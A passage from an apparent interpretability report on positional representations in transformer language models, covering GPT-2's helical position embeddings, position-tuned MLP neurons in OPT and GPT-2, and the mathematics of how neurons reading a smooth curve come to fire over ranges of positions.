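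The fairly steady lengths that Gibson measured in GPT-2 largely prevent this uneven shrinking of words. Gibson expects the same steadiness in position-like signals that a model builds for itself, such as the number of the current sentence, because these could also disturb the words if their lengths varied. The measurements rule out a long line through the origin as a description of the table. It is conjecture, however, that the lengths stay steady because this protects the words. This could be tested by training the same model with and without layer normalisation, or with and without a penalty on large weights, and comparing the tables.

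These pressures also seem insufficient. The OPT models use layer normalisation too, yet most sizes lack GPT-2's periodic similarities. And a steady length doesn't impose any order. A thousand random points on a sphere all have the same length, but point 300 has no particular relation to point 301. At most, the norm arguments explain why a curve that is already smooth bends round on itself.

### Why neighbouring positions stay alike

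The smoothness probably has more to do with language. Nearby words usually matter most to a prediction, and it rarely matters whether a word is 20 or 21 tokens away. A model that gives nearby positions similar vectors can learn a preference for nearby text once and apply it at every position. According to Kamoda and colleagues' account of earlier work, the waves in RoBERTa's position-embedding table help the model give high attention scores to close tokens.

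Dong and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the position curve supports local attention. When they removed the positional basis from the queries and keys, attention no longer fell off with distance in the version of TinyLlama without a position scheme. In the rotary version, attention became flatter even though the rotations were still in place. Because the models were already trained, the experiment doesn't show that local attention caused the curve to form.

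Studies also find that trained models tend to treat all positions alike, although nothing in the architecture enforces this. *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2021) measured how much of the variation in the dot products between position embeddings depends on distance alone. That share was higher in the second release of the ALBERT models, which had trained for longer, than in the first. For the fixed sinusoids of Vaswani and colleagues, the dot product depends only on distance, as *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) notes, so learned position embeddings seem to move towards a property that the sinusoids have by design.

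*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) made a similar check on attention heads, using the part of the attention score that comes only from the two position vectors. In some heads, this part hardly changed when both tokens shifted by the same number of positions. One head attended to the immediately preceding token wherever the text started. In other heads this part did change, but it was close to a periodic pattern that depends only on the distance between the tokens.

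Symmetry in the data may be one reason training pushes in this direction. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) studies words with a natural order or location, such as years and US states. If two such words occur together at a rate that depends only on the distance between them, the learned vectors consist of waves along that order or across that map. A cycle gives sine and cosine pairs, and an order with two ends gives Lissajous curves. The paper finds that word embeddings and the internal representations of language models agree well with this prediction. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result to other kinds of symmetry and recovers the known circle for the months of the year.

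Token positions could be another case. If training cuts texts at arbitrary points, the relation between tokens 300 and 302 is on average the same as between 700 and 702, and position vectors that work for both pairs would have a similar symmetry. This is conjecture, because the theorems concern words that occur together, not position indices. Positions near the start also differ from the rest because little text precedes them, which may be why the first 100 rows of OpenAI's tables depart from the helix.

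Song and Zhong found that the position curve is not smooth in a transformer trained on addition, which supports the view that the task matters. To add two numbers, a model has to match each digit with the digit in the same column of the other number, and the digit next to that one belongs to a different sum. The model therefore has to treat neighbouring positions differently, so a smooth code is less useful. The architecture alone evidently doesn't force smoothness, although we can't tell from one task which property of language encourages it.

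### What an average can hide

These results describe means over many texts, and a mean can be smooth even if no single text shows a smooth curve. For example, a unit could be off at the start of every text and switch fully on at some point between positions 250 and 350, depending on the words. Its activity would jump suddenly in each text, but the average over texts would rise gradually over 100 tokens. Song and Zhong's decomposition puts these jumps in the remainder, so a plot of pos(t) doesn't show them.

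Averages can also be smooth because many units with limited ranges overlap. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* works through an example in which points on a ring have vectors similar to their neighbours' and perpendicular to all others. The principal components of these vectors are exactly Fourier waves, and keeping only the largest produces faint ripples around each point's peak of similarity. Vectors that were similar only to their neighbours' thus form a smooth, rippling curve in a few dimensions.

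Tiling doesn't require many dimensions. Suppose 1,000 positions form a ring, tiled by many evenly spaced units whose bell-shaped tuning curves are each about 120 tokens wide at half height. Ten components hold 98% of the variance, which is close to the rank of about 11 that Song and Zhong estimate for GPT-2. That rank is therefore compatible with tiling by broad units as well as with a helix that has some extra bends, though narrower units would raise the rank.

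*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) reports a change of this kind in DINO, an image model. The paper examined how DINO represents the position of each patch in a picture, using averages over images and a classifier that predicts the position. In early layers the position code has a high rank and allows precise localisation. By the final layers it has shrunk to about two dimensions, the same number as the picture itself. The paper describes this as a shift from something like place cells to something like coordinates. High rank alone can't establish that the early code resembles place cells, since arbitrary codes with no localised units also have a high rank.

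Localised neurons may take a smooth curve as their input. *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* constructs a toy network whose input lies on a smooth curve and whose neurons are each active on one stretch of it. The positional basis in such a network would look the same with or without those neurons, at least until they wrote their outputs back into the residual stream. Finding out whether a language model contains such neurons therefore requires measuring the activity of single neurons at each position.

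## Which MLP neurons respond to position, and how are they found?

Voita and colleagues came across position neurons in the OPT models while looking for dead neurons, which never switch on for any text. Some neurons were almost dead, switching on only at the first few positions in every kind of text. Voita and colleagues therefore searched for all neurons whose activity depends on position, in models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

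### A score for dependence on position

The inputs were all 2,048 tokens long and came from Wikipedia, the DM Mathematics problem set, and a collection of code. A neuron that is on at positions 200 to 300 in all three domains is unlikely to be responding to particular words, because articles, problems and programs have little in common at those positions. Because every input is full length, every position also occurs equally often.

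At each token, Voita and colleagues recorded only whether the neuron was on or off. Let f(n) be the fraction of inputs in which a neuron is on at position n, and let f̄ be the average of f(n) over all T = 2,048 positions. Plotted against n, f(n) is the neuron's tuning curve. The score is the mutual information between the neuron's state and the token's position:

I = (1/T) Σₙ [ f(n) log(f(n)/f̄) + (1 − f(n)) log((1 − f(n))/(1 − f̄)) ].

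If the neuron is on equally often everywhere, f(n) equals f̄, both logarithms are zero and so is the score. An equivalent form is easier to work with:

I = H(f̄) − (1/T) Σₙ H(f(n)), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. It is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. The score is therefore the uncertainty about the neuron's state when the position is unknown, minus the average uncertainty once the position is known. Voita and colleagues selected the neurons that score above 0.05.

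Sampling noise is very unlikely to lift a neuron's score over this threshold. Measured frequencies always differ a little between positions, so even a neuron that doesn't respond to position scores above zero. On average, this noise adds at most about T/(2N) to the score, where N is the number of tokens. With a million tokens that is 0.001, and most experiments in the paper used more than five million.

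### Tiles and ramps can score the same

Some worked examples, calculated for this report using idealised neurons, show what kinds of neuron pass the threshold. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithm, and these examples use natural logarithms.

A neuron that is on at exactly half the positions, whatever the text, gets the highest possible score. Its average f̄ is 0.5, and no uncertainty remains once the position is known, so it scores H(0.5) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

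In the second example, the probability that the neuron is on rises linearly from 0 at the start of the input to 1 at the end. The average f̄ is again 0.5, but at almost every position it is now uncertain whether the neuron is on. The average of H(p) as p runs from 0 to 1 is exactly 0.5, so the score is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19.

The third neuron is always on at the first 17 positions and never on elsewhere, so again no uncertainty remains. But f̄ is only 17/2,048, or 0.0083, so there was little uncertainty to begin with. The score is H(0.0083) = 0.048, just below the threshold, and the search misses this neuron.

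The table adds two more cases and a second measure, the share of the variance in the neuron's on/off state that position explains.

| Idealised neuron | Score | Selected? | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at half the positions | 0.69 | yes | 100% |
| On at 99 neighbouring positions | 0.19 | yes | 100% |
| Probability of being on rises from 0 to 1 | 0.19 | yes | 33% |
| On at the first 17 positions | 0.048 | no | 100% |
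| Probability of being on rises from 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.043 | no | 8% |

The score does not distinguish tiles from ramps. A perfect tile 99 positions wide, which is an ideal unit for tiling, gets the same 0.19 as a ramp across the whole input, which is what a smooth code would produce. The score also does not depend on the order of positions, so it would stay the same if the tile's 99 positions were scattered across the input. Counting the neurons above the threshold therefore shows how many depend on position, but not whether they tile the input.

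The threshold can also miss narrow tiles. The neurons that prompted the search are active only at the first few positions, but with the natural logarithm, even a neuron that marks its range perfectly fails the test if that range is shorter than 18 positions. With base 2, every score is 1.44 times as large, and the shortest range that passes is 12 positions. In either case, a model could have many neurons that mark very short ranges, and none of them would appear in the results.

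The threshold can also miss broad dependence on position, as the last row shows, and a neuron just above it may depend mostly on the text. If a neuron's probability of being on rises from 0.23 to 0.77, it scores 0.05, but position removes only 7% of the uncertainty about its state. Voita and colleagues write that the threshold gives neurons whose firing frequency depends on position rather than content, which is accurate for high scores but too strong for scores near 0.05.

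Reducing activity to on or off also discards its magnitude. A neuron that is always on, and whose activity rises steadily from 1 to 5 over the input, would be an excellent position signal for a later layer, but it scores zero because its state never changes. The test therefore favours neurons that switch, which matters when asking whether position is coded by localized units or by smooth directions.

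Explained variance can take the strength of activity into account and does not penalise narrow ranges. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) used it earlier on translation models. For the highest-ranked neurons in an English–Spanish model, the paper computed how much of the variance in activity disappears once the position in the sentence is known. Many of these neurons tracked position. The paper suggests that position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, whereas information about the current word is often spread over many. Explained variance can be misleading for neurons that are almost never on. If a neuron is on only once in the sample, the position where that happened appears to explain some of its activity, so the measure needs a minimum number of firings.

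### Four types of tuning curve

Because the score doesn't measure the shape of a neuron's tuning curve, Voita and colleagues sorted the selected neurons by that shape into four types, each with a strong and a weak form.

In the strong form of an oscillatory neuron, f(n) is 1 throughout several ranges of positions and 0 between them, so position alone determines whether the neuron is on. In the weak form, f(n) only comes close to 0 and 1.

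The second type also reaches both extremes but does not oscillate. These neurons are usually on before some position and off after it, or the reverse. For example, a neuron that switches off at position 600 separates early positions from late ones. The strong form again indicates a range of positions almost perfectly, while the weak form does so approximately.

A neuron of the third type reaches only one extreme. For example, it might always be off after position 600, whatever the text, while at earlier positions the text affects whether it is on. In the weak form, the neuron is occasionally on after position 600 too.

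The remaining neurons depend on position but have no range over which f(n) stays at 0 or 1. This group includes the straight ramp from 0 to 1, which reaches those values only at its ends. The strong and weak forms differ in how well f(n) at one position predicts f(n) at the next, so a strong neuron's plot is a thin line, while a weak neuron's is a thick, noisy band. Neurons in this group typically score lower than the others.

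The paper doesn't give numerical limits for the types, such as how close to 1 a value must be, so another researcher might draw the boundaries differently. The strong forms of the first two types are the least ambiguous. Their averages also can't hide differences between texts, since a neuron with f(n) = 1 is on at position n in every text tested. The averages in a ramp-shaped tuning curve could hide such differences.

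In most models, the number of position neurons per layer rises and falls twice, once within roughly the first third of the layers and again in the rest, where the patterns are weaker. Voita and colleagues suggest that the early neurons help detect local patterns, such as short sequences of tokens, and that the later ones help the model use longer contexts. They also found neurons that detect particular tokens and short sequences in the first third. Their hypothesis is based on the position neurons' location, and they did not test what either group does.

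### Ten neurons in the second layer of OPT-125M

The main evidence for tiling comes from the smallest OPT model, whose second layer has ten strong oscillatory neurons. A plot of the positions at which each neuron is active shows similar ranges, shifted from one neuron to another. According to Voita and colleagues, the ten together cover all positions and none is redundant.

How surprising this is depends on how much of the input each neuron covers. Suppose ten unrelated neurons are each on at half the positions. The chance that all ten are off at a given position is 1 in 1,024, so on average they leave two of the 2,048 positions uncovered. If each is on at a tenth of the positions, they leave about 35% uncovered. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that the neurons are related, unless their ranges are narrow.

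The paper doesn't define redundancy, so its absence alone doesn't show how wide the ranges are. It may mean that removing any one neuron would leave some positions uncovered. In a perfectly regular arrangement, each of the ten neurons must then be on at between a tenth and a fifth of the positions. Below a tenth, they could not cover every position, and at a fifth or more, each neuron's two neighbours would together cover its whole range. On a looser reading, each neuron only has to add some information about position, and the ranges could be much wider.

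The even shifts are harder to explain as an accident. The ten neurons are all of the strong oscillatory neurons in that layer, so they weren't picked from its thousands of neurons because they happened to fill the gaps. However, Voita and colleagues chose the layer as an example, and they report no measure of coverage for other layers or models. The even shifts are therefore good evidence that this layer contains a coordinated set, but much weaker evidence that such sets are common.

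Unlike simple tiles, the ten neurons are also each on over several separate ranges. If the whole pattern repeated every 500 positions, for example, positions 300, 800, 1,300 and 1,800 would switch on the same neurons, just as positions a full turn apart on a helix share an angle. Neurons that switch only once could act as the helix's height, since one that switches off at position 600 separates 300 from 800. Voita and colleagues conclude that oscillatory neurons, combined with neurons that mark wider ranges, let the smaller models determine absolute position rather accurately.

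They infer this from the tuning curves and did not train a decoder to measure how accurately the neurons identify position. Full coverage means that at least one of the ten neurons always adds its output vector to the residual stream. Decoding doesn't require full coverage, since ten silent neurons are also a recognisable pattern.

Voita and colleagues did not silence the ten neurons and measure the effect on predictions, so their result does not show whether later layers use those vectors. It also does not rule out a smooth code in the same model, because the neurons' input could itself be a smooth curve. The source of the oscillation is unclear, since OPT-125M's embedding table lacks the periodic similarity found in GPT-2's.

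### Position neurons in GPT-2

Voita and colleagues acknowledge that the OPT results might depend on that family's design or on ReLU. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) repeated the mutual-information test on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a smoother nonlinearity than ReLU. They found similar results, with position neurons concentrated in the first three layers and showing a variety of tuning curves.

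They mainly wanted to know whether separately trained models develop the same neurons. They took five copies of GPT-2 medium that Stanford had trained from different random starting values. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each of the other copies whose activity correlated with it most closely over 100 million tokens. A high correlation could arise just because all the neurons in a layer carry much the same signal, so they repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random weighted mixtures of them. They called a neuron universal if its real correlation, averaged over the other four copies, exceeded its correlation with the mixtures by more than 0.5. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons qualified, and some of these are position neurons.

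Single neurons in the other copies match universal position neurons better than random mixtures of neurons do. If the position signal were spread evenly over a layer, both would match about equally well, so at least some of the position tuning belongs to individual neurons and recurs across training runs. A few recurring neurons do not make a tiling, though, and Gurnee and colleagues report no set in GPT-2 like the ten in OPT-125M. Their correlations also come from inputs of 512 tokens, half of GPT-2's maximum.

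Gurnee and colleagues also mention 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a sequence. Because the marker is at position 0, this response alone doesn't show whether the neurons detect the token or its position. The mutual-information test would miss them either way, because even a perfect detector of position 0 scores 0.014 on inputs of 512 tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues find it surprising that position neurons exist, because the position embedding table could supply the same information. Suppose a neuron has activity a(n) at position n and output vector u, so that it adds a(n)u to the residual stream. Training could have added a(n)u to row n of the table instead. Later layers would then receive the same vector more reliably, because row n is identical in every text, while a neuron's activity varies somewhat.

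They raise the same puzzle about neurons that detect a single token, since the token's embedding could also hold whatever such a neuron adds. They suggest that these neurons extend the capacity of the token embedding. GPT-2 may need this because it uses the token table both to read tokens and to predict them, and a vector that suits one purpose may not suit the other. This reason doesn't apply to position, because GPT-2 uses the position table only as input.

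Two other explanations for position neurons seem possible, though both are conjectures. First, a signal stored in the embedding table to help the sixth layer might disturb the first attention layer, which reads the table directly. A neuron's output reaches only later layers, so it avoids this problem. Second, a pattern that extends over hundreds of positions may be easier to learn with one neuron than with hundreds of separate rows. Row 300 of the table learns only from its effects at position 300 and on later tokens that attend there, while a neuron's weights learn from every position.

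### Are MLP layers key-value memories?

Voita and colleagues also use position neurons to challenge a popular account of MLP layers that Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. In this account, an MLP layer works like a memory. A neuron's input weights wᵢ act as a key, and its output vector uᵢ is the value that the layer retrieves when the input matches the key. The account's empirical claims are that keys match patterns in text and that values favour some next tokens over others. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) adds that Geva and colleagues found such pattern detectors in all layers and that people could interpret the patterns.

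Many OPT neurons fit this description. For example, a neuron that detects forms of the word "school" promotes tokens such as "district". It also suppresses the forms of "school" themselves, and more than 80% of the token-detecting neurons likewise suppress the tokens that activate them.

Strong position neurons seem to fit neither half of the key-value account. Their keys do not match textual patterns, because position determines when the neurons switch on, regardless of the text. Voita and colleagues add that the neurons' values do not appear to encode a meaningful preference among next tokens. The claim about keys is convincing for neurons whose tuning curves reach exactly 0 and 1 in text as different as articles and code.

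The evidence about the values is weaker. Researchers interpret a value by comparing the neuron's output vector with the vectors the model uses to predict each token and seeing which tokens score highest and lowest. This works best near the end of the network. A vector added in the second of twelve layers passes through ten more before the prediction, which can change it substantially. We would therefore expect a list of unrelated tokens from an early neuron that mainly informs later layers, but a neuron that indirectly affects particular words could also produce such a list.

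GPT-2 medium has clearer exceptions, because Gurnee and colleagues changed the neurons' activity and observed the effect. One neuron in the last layer hardly alters which tokens the model prefers. Raising its activity increases the scale factor by which the final layer normalisation divides the residual stream, which generally makes the model less certain of its prediction. Another neuron makes an attention head in the next layer attend more to the first token, which largely switches that head off. When Gurnee and colleagues removed this neuron's contribution to the head's input, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. Neither neuron works by storing a preference for particular words. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that only the late MLP layers build predictions by promoting and suppressing tokens.

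Researchers still use the key-value account despite these objections, partly because the name refers to two different things. One is the empirical claim about textual patterns and next tokens, which position neurons contradict. The other is the algebraic fact that an MLP layer's output is always a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by one neuron's activity, plus a constant vector. This is true of position neurons too. In that sense, a strong position neuron is a memory entry whose key is a range of positions and whose value is a vector that later layers can read.

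Recent work relies mainly on the algebra. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the decomposition as background for a study of arithmetic, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare individual neurons with SAE features. Neurons and SAE features scored in a similar range on a standard set of tests. In one test, a small classifier identified properties of the text, such as its sentiment, from the activity of neurons or features. In Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it was right 83% of the time with neurons and 85% with SAE features.

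A randomly initialised model scored 80% on the same test, so the narrow gap could be due as much to an easy test as to the quality of the neurons. These tests also cover concepts in text, so a position neuron would score poorly on most of them even if it identified its range of positions perfectly.

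## How can a smooth curve make a neuron fire over a range of positions?

An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of its input and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the input contains a helix like the one in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, these two steps are enough to make the neuron fire over ranges of positions. This conclusion is derived from the formulas for the helix and the neuron, not from measurements of a circuit. Voita and colleagues recorded when OPT's position neurons are on, but did not analyse the weights through which those neurons receive positional information.

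### What the neuron receives

On a helix, position t has a cosine and a sine coordinate, both with angle ωt, and a height that grows in proportion to t. The neuron multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds the results. The cosine and sine again combine into a single wave, so whatever the weights are, the neuron receives

s(t) = A cos(ωt − φ) + ct + b.

A is how strongly the weights pick up the circle, φ is the point on the circle where that part of the input peaks, and c is the slope from the height. The constant b includes the neuron's bias and anything else that is the same at every position. For a ReLU neuron, the activity is max(0, s(t)).

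If height has no effect on the neuron (c = 0), the neuron is on wherever cos(ωt − φ) is greater than −b/A. It therefore fires over one range of positions per turn, covering a fraction arccos(−b/A)/π of the turn. If b is above A, the neuron is always on, and if b is below −A, it never fires.

If the weights have no component along the circle (A = 0), the neuron's input is a straight line and the neuron switches once, at t = −b/c. Its on/off state shows which side of that point a position is on, and its activity is a ramp on the side where it is on. If the line stays above zero at every position, the neuron never switches and its activity is a ramp throughout.

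With both parts present, when |c| is greater than Aω, the input only rises or only falls, so the neuron still switches at most once. When |c| is smaller, the neuron fires over ranges whose width changes with position. Take a period of 400 tokens, A = 1, φ = 0, c = 0.001 and b = −1.5. The neuron stays off until about position 750, then is on for about 100 tokens around position 800, 160 around 1,200 and 210 around 1,600. The ten neurons in OPT-125M have similar ranges apart from a shift, so if they do take a helix as input, their weights on its height must be close to zero.

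### From input to tuning curve

The words also contribute to the neuron's input. Suppose their contribution varies from text to text, following a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The neuron is then on at position t with probability Φ(s(t)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This formula produces all four types of tuning curve that Voita and colleagues describe, depending on how large s(t) is compared with σ.

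| Input from position | Firing frequency | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Swings repeatedly between −3σ and 3σ | Swings between 0.001 and 0.999 | Oscillatory |
| Rises from −3σ to 3σ | Rises from 0.001 to 0.999 | Both extremes, no oscillation |
| Rises from −3σ to 0 | Rises from 0.001 to 0.5 | One extreme |
| Rises from −σ to σ | Rises from 0.16 to 0.84 | Neither extreme |

Larger swings relative to σ produce the strong forms, and smaller swings produce the weak forms. But the match is only weak evidence for a helix, because a straight line would also produce every type except the oscillatory one.

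Layer normalisation makes A and c depend on the length of the whole vector, while the neuron's own constant stays fixed. With a period of 400 and b = −0.8, the neuron is on for about 82 tokens per turn when A = 1, but for only 61 when A = 0.9 and for 96 when A = 1.1. Narrow ranges therefore keep the same edges in every text only if the scale is nearly constant. The steady lengths that Gibson measured in GPT-2's position table help keep it so, but the words affect the scale too.

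The nonlinearity also matters. With ReLU, the edges of a range depend only on the ratios between A, c and b, so doubling all three changes only the strength of the activity. GPT-2's smoother function gives clean ranges only when the input is large. With A = 1 and b = −0.8, its output peaks at 0.12 and lies between −0.17 and −0.06 over most of the rest of the turn, so the neuron doesn't switch clearly between on and off. With A = 10 and b = −8, it peaks at 1.95 and is close to zero almost everywhere else. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons in GPT-2 tend to have large weights and a large negative constant, the combination that narrow ranges require. However, those statistics cover all universal neurons, not just position neurons.

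In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) measured something close to this mechanism for numbers in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, as it added two numbers below 100. The model represents each number by a line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers fitted the inputs of individual neurons with the same kind of formula as s(t), using a linear term and four cosines for each of the two numbers and for their sum. They then kept the most influential 1% of neurons, replaced these neurons' real inputs with the fitted ones, and fixed all other neurons at their average activity. The model performed about 75% as well as it did with those neurons' real inputs.

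So neurons in a trained language model can read a helix in roughly this way. However, the formula doesn't account for the remaining quarter of the performance, and this evidence concerns the values of numbers rather than the positions of tokens.

### Ten copies around one circle

On a circle with a period of 400 tokens, a neuron with A = 1, c = 0 and b = −0.8 is on where the cosine exceeds 0.8. That is within 41 tokens of each peak, or about 82 tokens in every 400. Ten neurons with these values cover the whole circle if each peaks 40 tokens after the last, which means its weights point 36 degrees further round the circle. Three neurons are then on at each peak, and two everywhere else.

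These units are graded, unlike the boxes in the earlier comparison of codes. Ten tokens after one neuron's peak, that neuron's activity is 0.19 and the next neuron's is 0.09. Twenty tokens after the peak, both are at 0.15. So a later layer can still recover fine differences in position from the strength of the activity.

With b = −0.8, each neuron's range is slightly more than a fifth of the turn, so any one of the ten neurons is redundant. All ten are needed only if b is between about −0.81 and −0.95. At b = −0.9, each neuron is on for 57 tokens per turn, and their combined on/off states divide the turn into 20 stretches of about 20 tokens.

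The pattern repeats every turn, though. The neurons that are on at position 300 are on again at 700, 1,100, 1,500 and 1,900, and adding more copies wouldn't help, because they all depend on the same circle. To tell the turns apart, the model needs neurons that respond to the height. Five threshold neurons that switch on at positions 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000 would identify the turn in an input of 2,048 tokens. With b = −0.9, the fifteen neurons distinguish about 100 stretches. Doing the same with one range per neuron would take about 50 neurons. Voita and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for the smaller OPT models.

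A second wave can also separate the turns. Suppose a neuron receives one cosine with a period of 400 and another with a period of 3,000, both peaking at position 700, and has b = −1.7. The two waves add up to 2 at position 700 but only about 1.67 at positions 300 and 1,100, so the neuron is on only for about 100 tokens of the input, around position 700. A height that rises in a straight line cannot isolate a middle turn, as the four-turn helix showed. A position curve that turns in several planes could feed ordinary tiles directly, without any threshold neurons.

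### OPT-125M and the missing wave

This derivation doesn't easily explain OPT-125M. A neuron can switch on and off repeatedly only if something in its input goes up and down. OPT-125M has the oscillatory neurons, but Luo and Love report that its position embeddings lack GPT-2's periodic similarity.

The table may contain a wave that is too weak to show in the similarities. A wave's contribution to a cosine similarity is proportional to the square of its size, so a wave with 2% of the embeddings' squared length would add ripples of only 0.02 to the heat map. Its radius would still be 14% of the embeddings' length, and a neuron could make up for the difference with weights seven times as large. This works only if the words contribute little in the same directions, because the weights amplify them too. In their post, Luo and Love say that OPT-125M loses the periodic structure, but their closing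 discussion lists this model, the smallest OPT, among those whose similarity declines "with oscillations".

The wave may instead arise inside the network. Neurons in the second layer receive the output of two attention sublayers and one MLP, as well as the embeddings. An attention head that averages over all earlier tokens is an unlikely source, because averaging flattens waves. If a wave has a period of 400 tokens, the average at position 1,000 retains at most about 13% of its amplitude. A head that looks back a fixed number of tokens can pass on a wave only if its input already contains one.

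The first MLP could turn a steady rise with position into a zigzag. Suppose three of its neurons start to ramp up at positions 500, 1,000 and 1,500, and their output vectors push down, up and down along the direction of the rise. The rise and the ramps then add up to a zigzag, which could make a second-layer neuron fire over several separate ranges of positions.

Two results from Voita and colleagues suggest that the oscillation comes from the position table. A model they trained without position embeddings developed threshold neurons but no oscillatory ones, so threshold neurons don't inevitably lead to oscillatory ones, even though they could in principle produce the oscillation. In a model of the same size with position embeddings, oscillatory neurons were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. If those neurons respond to a wave in the table, the wave should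 also have grown during the second half of training. Anyone who retrained the model could check this.

A more direct test would use the neurons' input weights, which are public for OPT. For each of the ten neurons, one could multiply its input weights by all 2,048 position vectors, allowing for layer normalisation, and check whether the result is above threshold at the positions where the neuron fires. A Fourier transform, which splits a curve into waves, would then show whether the ten resulting curves share a main frequency and have evenly spaced phases. If the position vectors alone don't reproduce the firing ranges, the same calculation on the average output of each earlier attention layer and MLP would show where the rest of the input comes from.

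A causal test could remove the plane of the wave from the position embedding table. If the oscillation stops, the neurons depend on that plane. Giving every token the embedding for a position 100 places later should move all the ranges 100 tokens earlier.

OPT-350M would make a useful comparison, since its embeddings do resemble GPT-2's and it has position neurons. But it also differs from the other OPT models in applying layer normalisation after each attention block and MLP instead of before.

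### What ranges allow a later layer to do

Queries, keys, values and neuron inputs are all weighted sums of the residual stream, and a weighted sum can produce only functions of the same form as s(t) from a single helix. A head can't use these functions to produce a key score that is high at positions 200 to 300 and low everywhere else, but it can do so using units that mark short ranges.

*Rethinking positional encoding* (Zheng, Ramasinghe and Lucey, 2021) develops the general theory for small networks that store a picture by learning the brightness at each coordinate. The codes for N positions form the rows of a table. A weighted sum of the table's columns can match any N target values if the table has rank N, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. With a lower rank, it cannot match every set of targets.

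They then consider codes made from shifted basis functions, in which every unit has the same tuning curve with a different centre. If the curve is a sine wave, this achieves very little, because

sin(f(t − x)) = sin(ft) cos(fx) − cos(ft) sin(fx),

and so every shifted copy is a mixture of the same two functions. The rank is 2 however many copies there are.

In the ten-neuron example, the nonlinearity raises the rank from 3 to 10. The ten inputs have rank 3 because each is a mixture of a cosine, a sine and a constant. After the nonlinearity, only two neurons are on between any two neighbouring peaks, and their activities are not proportional to each other, so a weighted sum of the ten outputs can be zero everywhere only if all its weights are zero. A later layer can therefore form ten independent functions of position within the turn instead of three.

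At the other extreme, each unit could respond to exactly one position. This gives full rank, but nothing learned about position 300 carries over to 301. Zheng and colleagues describe a trade-off between rank, which allows a network to memorise arbitrary values, and distance preservation, which means that nearby positions have similar codes and helps it generalise. Bell-shaped (Gaussian) tuning curves are a compromise whose width sets the balance. To measure the rank of such codes they use the stable rank, which counts directions in proportion to how much of the variation they hold. For bells with standard deviation σ, as a fraction of the whole range, it is

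1 / (2√π σ),

provided that there are enough positions and units. Bells with a standard deviation of 50 tokens in an input of 1,000 have a stable rank of about 5.6.

The usual alternative is random Fourier features, which are sines and cosines with frequencies drawn from a normal distribution. If σ_f is the standard deviation of the frequencies, in cycles over the whole range, the stable rank is √(2π) σ_f. Setting this equal to the stable rank of the bells gives σ σ_f = 1/(2√2 π), or about 0.11. The 50-token bells therefore have the same stable rank as waves whose frequencies have a standard deviation of about 2.25 cycles, and at this setting the two codes also preserve distances equally well. So localized units have no general advantage over waves for a linear readout. They do have an advantage over one wave or a few, so the argument for turning position into ranges is stronger when the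 position curve contains fewer wavelengths.

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues fit this theory. They trained linear networks to reproduce rows of pixels from a photograph and tested them on pixels left out of training. With one unit per position, the networks fit the training pixels well but predicted the others poorly, while with a single sine they did badly on both. Gaussian units performed about as well as random Fourier features, and more consistently when there were few units, because the Fourier results depended on which frequencies were randomly drawn.

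In another experiment they trained a four-layer ReLU network. When they gave it the bare coordinate, it learned slowly, and the rank of its hidden layers rose during training. Gaussian or Fourier codes already had enough rank, so the network learned faster with them. This is fairly direct evidence that an MLP will expand a low-dimensional coordinate when the task requires it, although a rise in rank doesn't show that the hidden units were localized.

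Their work on two-dimensional pictures also exposes a limit of the fifteen-neuron code. If separate units encode the horizontal and vertical coordinates, a linear readout can only add a function of one to a function of the other. The turn and the place within the turn are two such coordinates. A linear readout of the ten circle neurons and five threshold neurons can raise its output at positions 300, 700, 1,100 and so on together, or across the whole second turn, but not around 700 alone. That takes another nonlinear layer, in which a neuron fires only when the right circle neuron is on, the threshold neuron for position 400 is on and the one for 800 is off.

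Expressiveness also doesn't explain why an MLP would compute these ranges. Training could have put them into the position table from the start, as Gurnee and colleagues' puzzle about position neurons implies.

### When tiling is the best solution

A theory from neuroscience addresses why units might become localized without anyone designing them to. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, set out to explain neurons such as place cells. They consider a network that turns each input xₜ into a list of activities yₜ and tries to preserve similarity, by making

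Σ (xₜ·xₛ − α − yₜ·yₛ)²

as small as possible over all pairs of inputs t and s. The number α is a threshold for counting two inputs as similar.

If activities can be negative and α is zero, the best solution is to project the inputs onto their top principal components. For a helix, this gives the helix back. The result changes when activities cannot be negative, as in a ReLU neuron, and α is above zero. Pairs of inputs more similar than α still get similar outputs. For less similar pairs, the ideal yₜ·yₛ would be negative, but the lowest possible value is zero, which requires that no unit be active for both inputs. Dissimilar inputs therefore activate separate sets of units, and each unit responds to one neighbourhood.

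For inputs spaced evenly around a circle, Sengupta and colleagues derive the shape of the tuning curves from a simplified version of this objective. Each is

A max(0, cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ),

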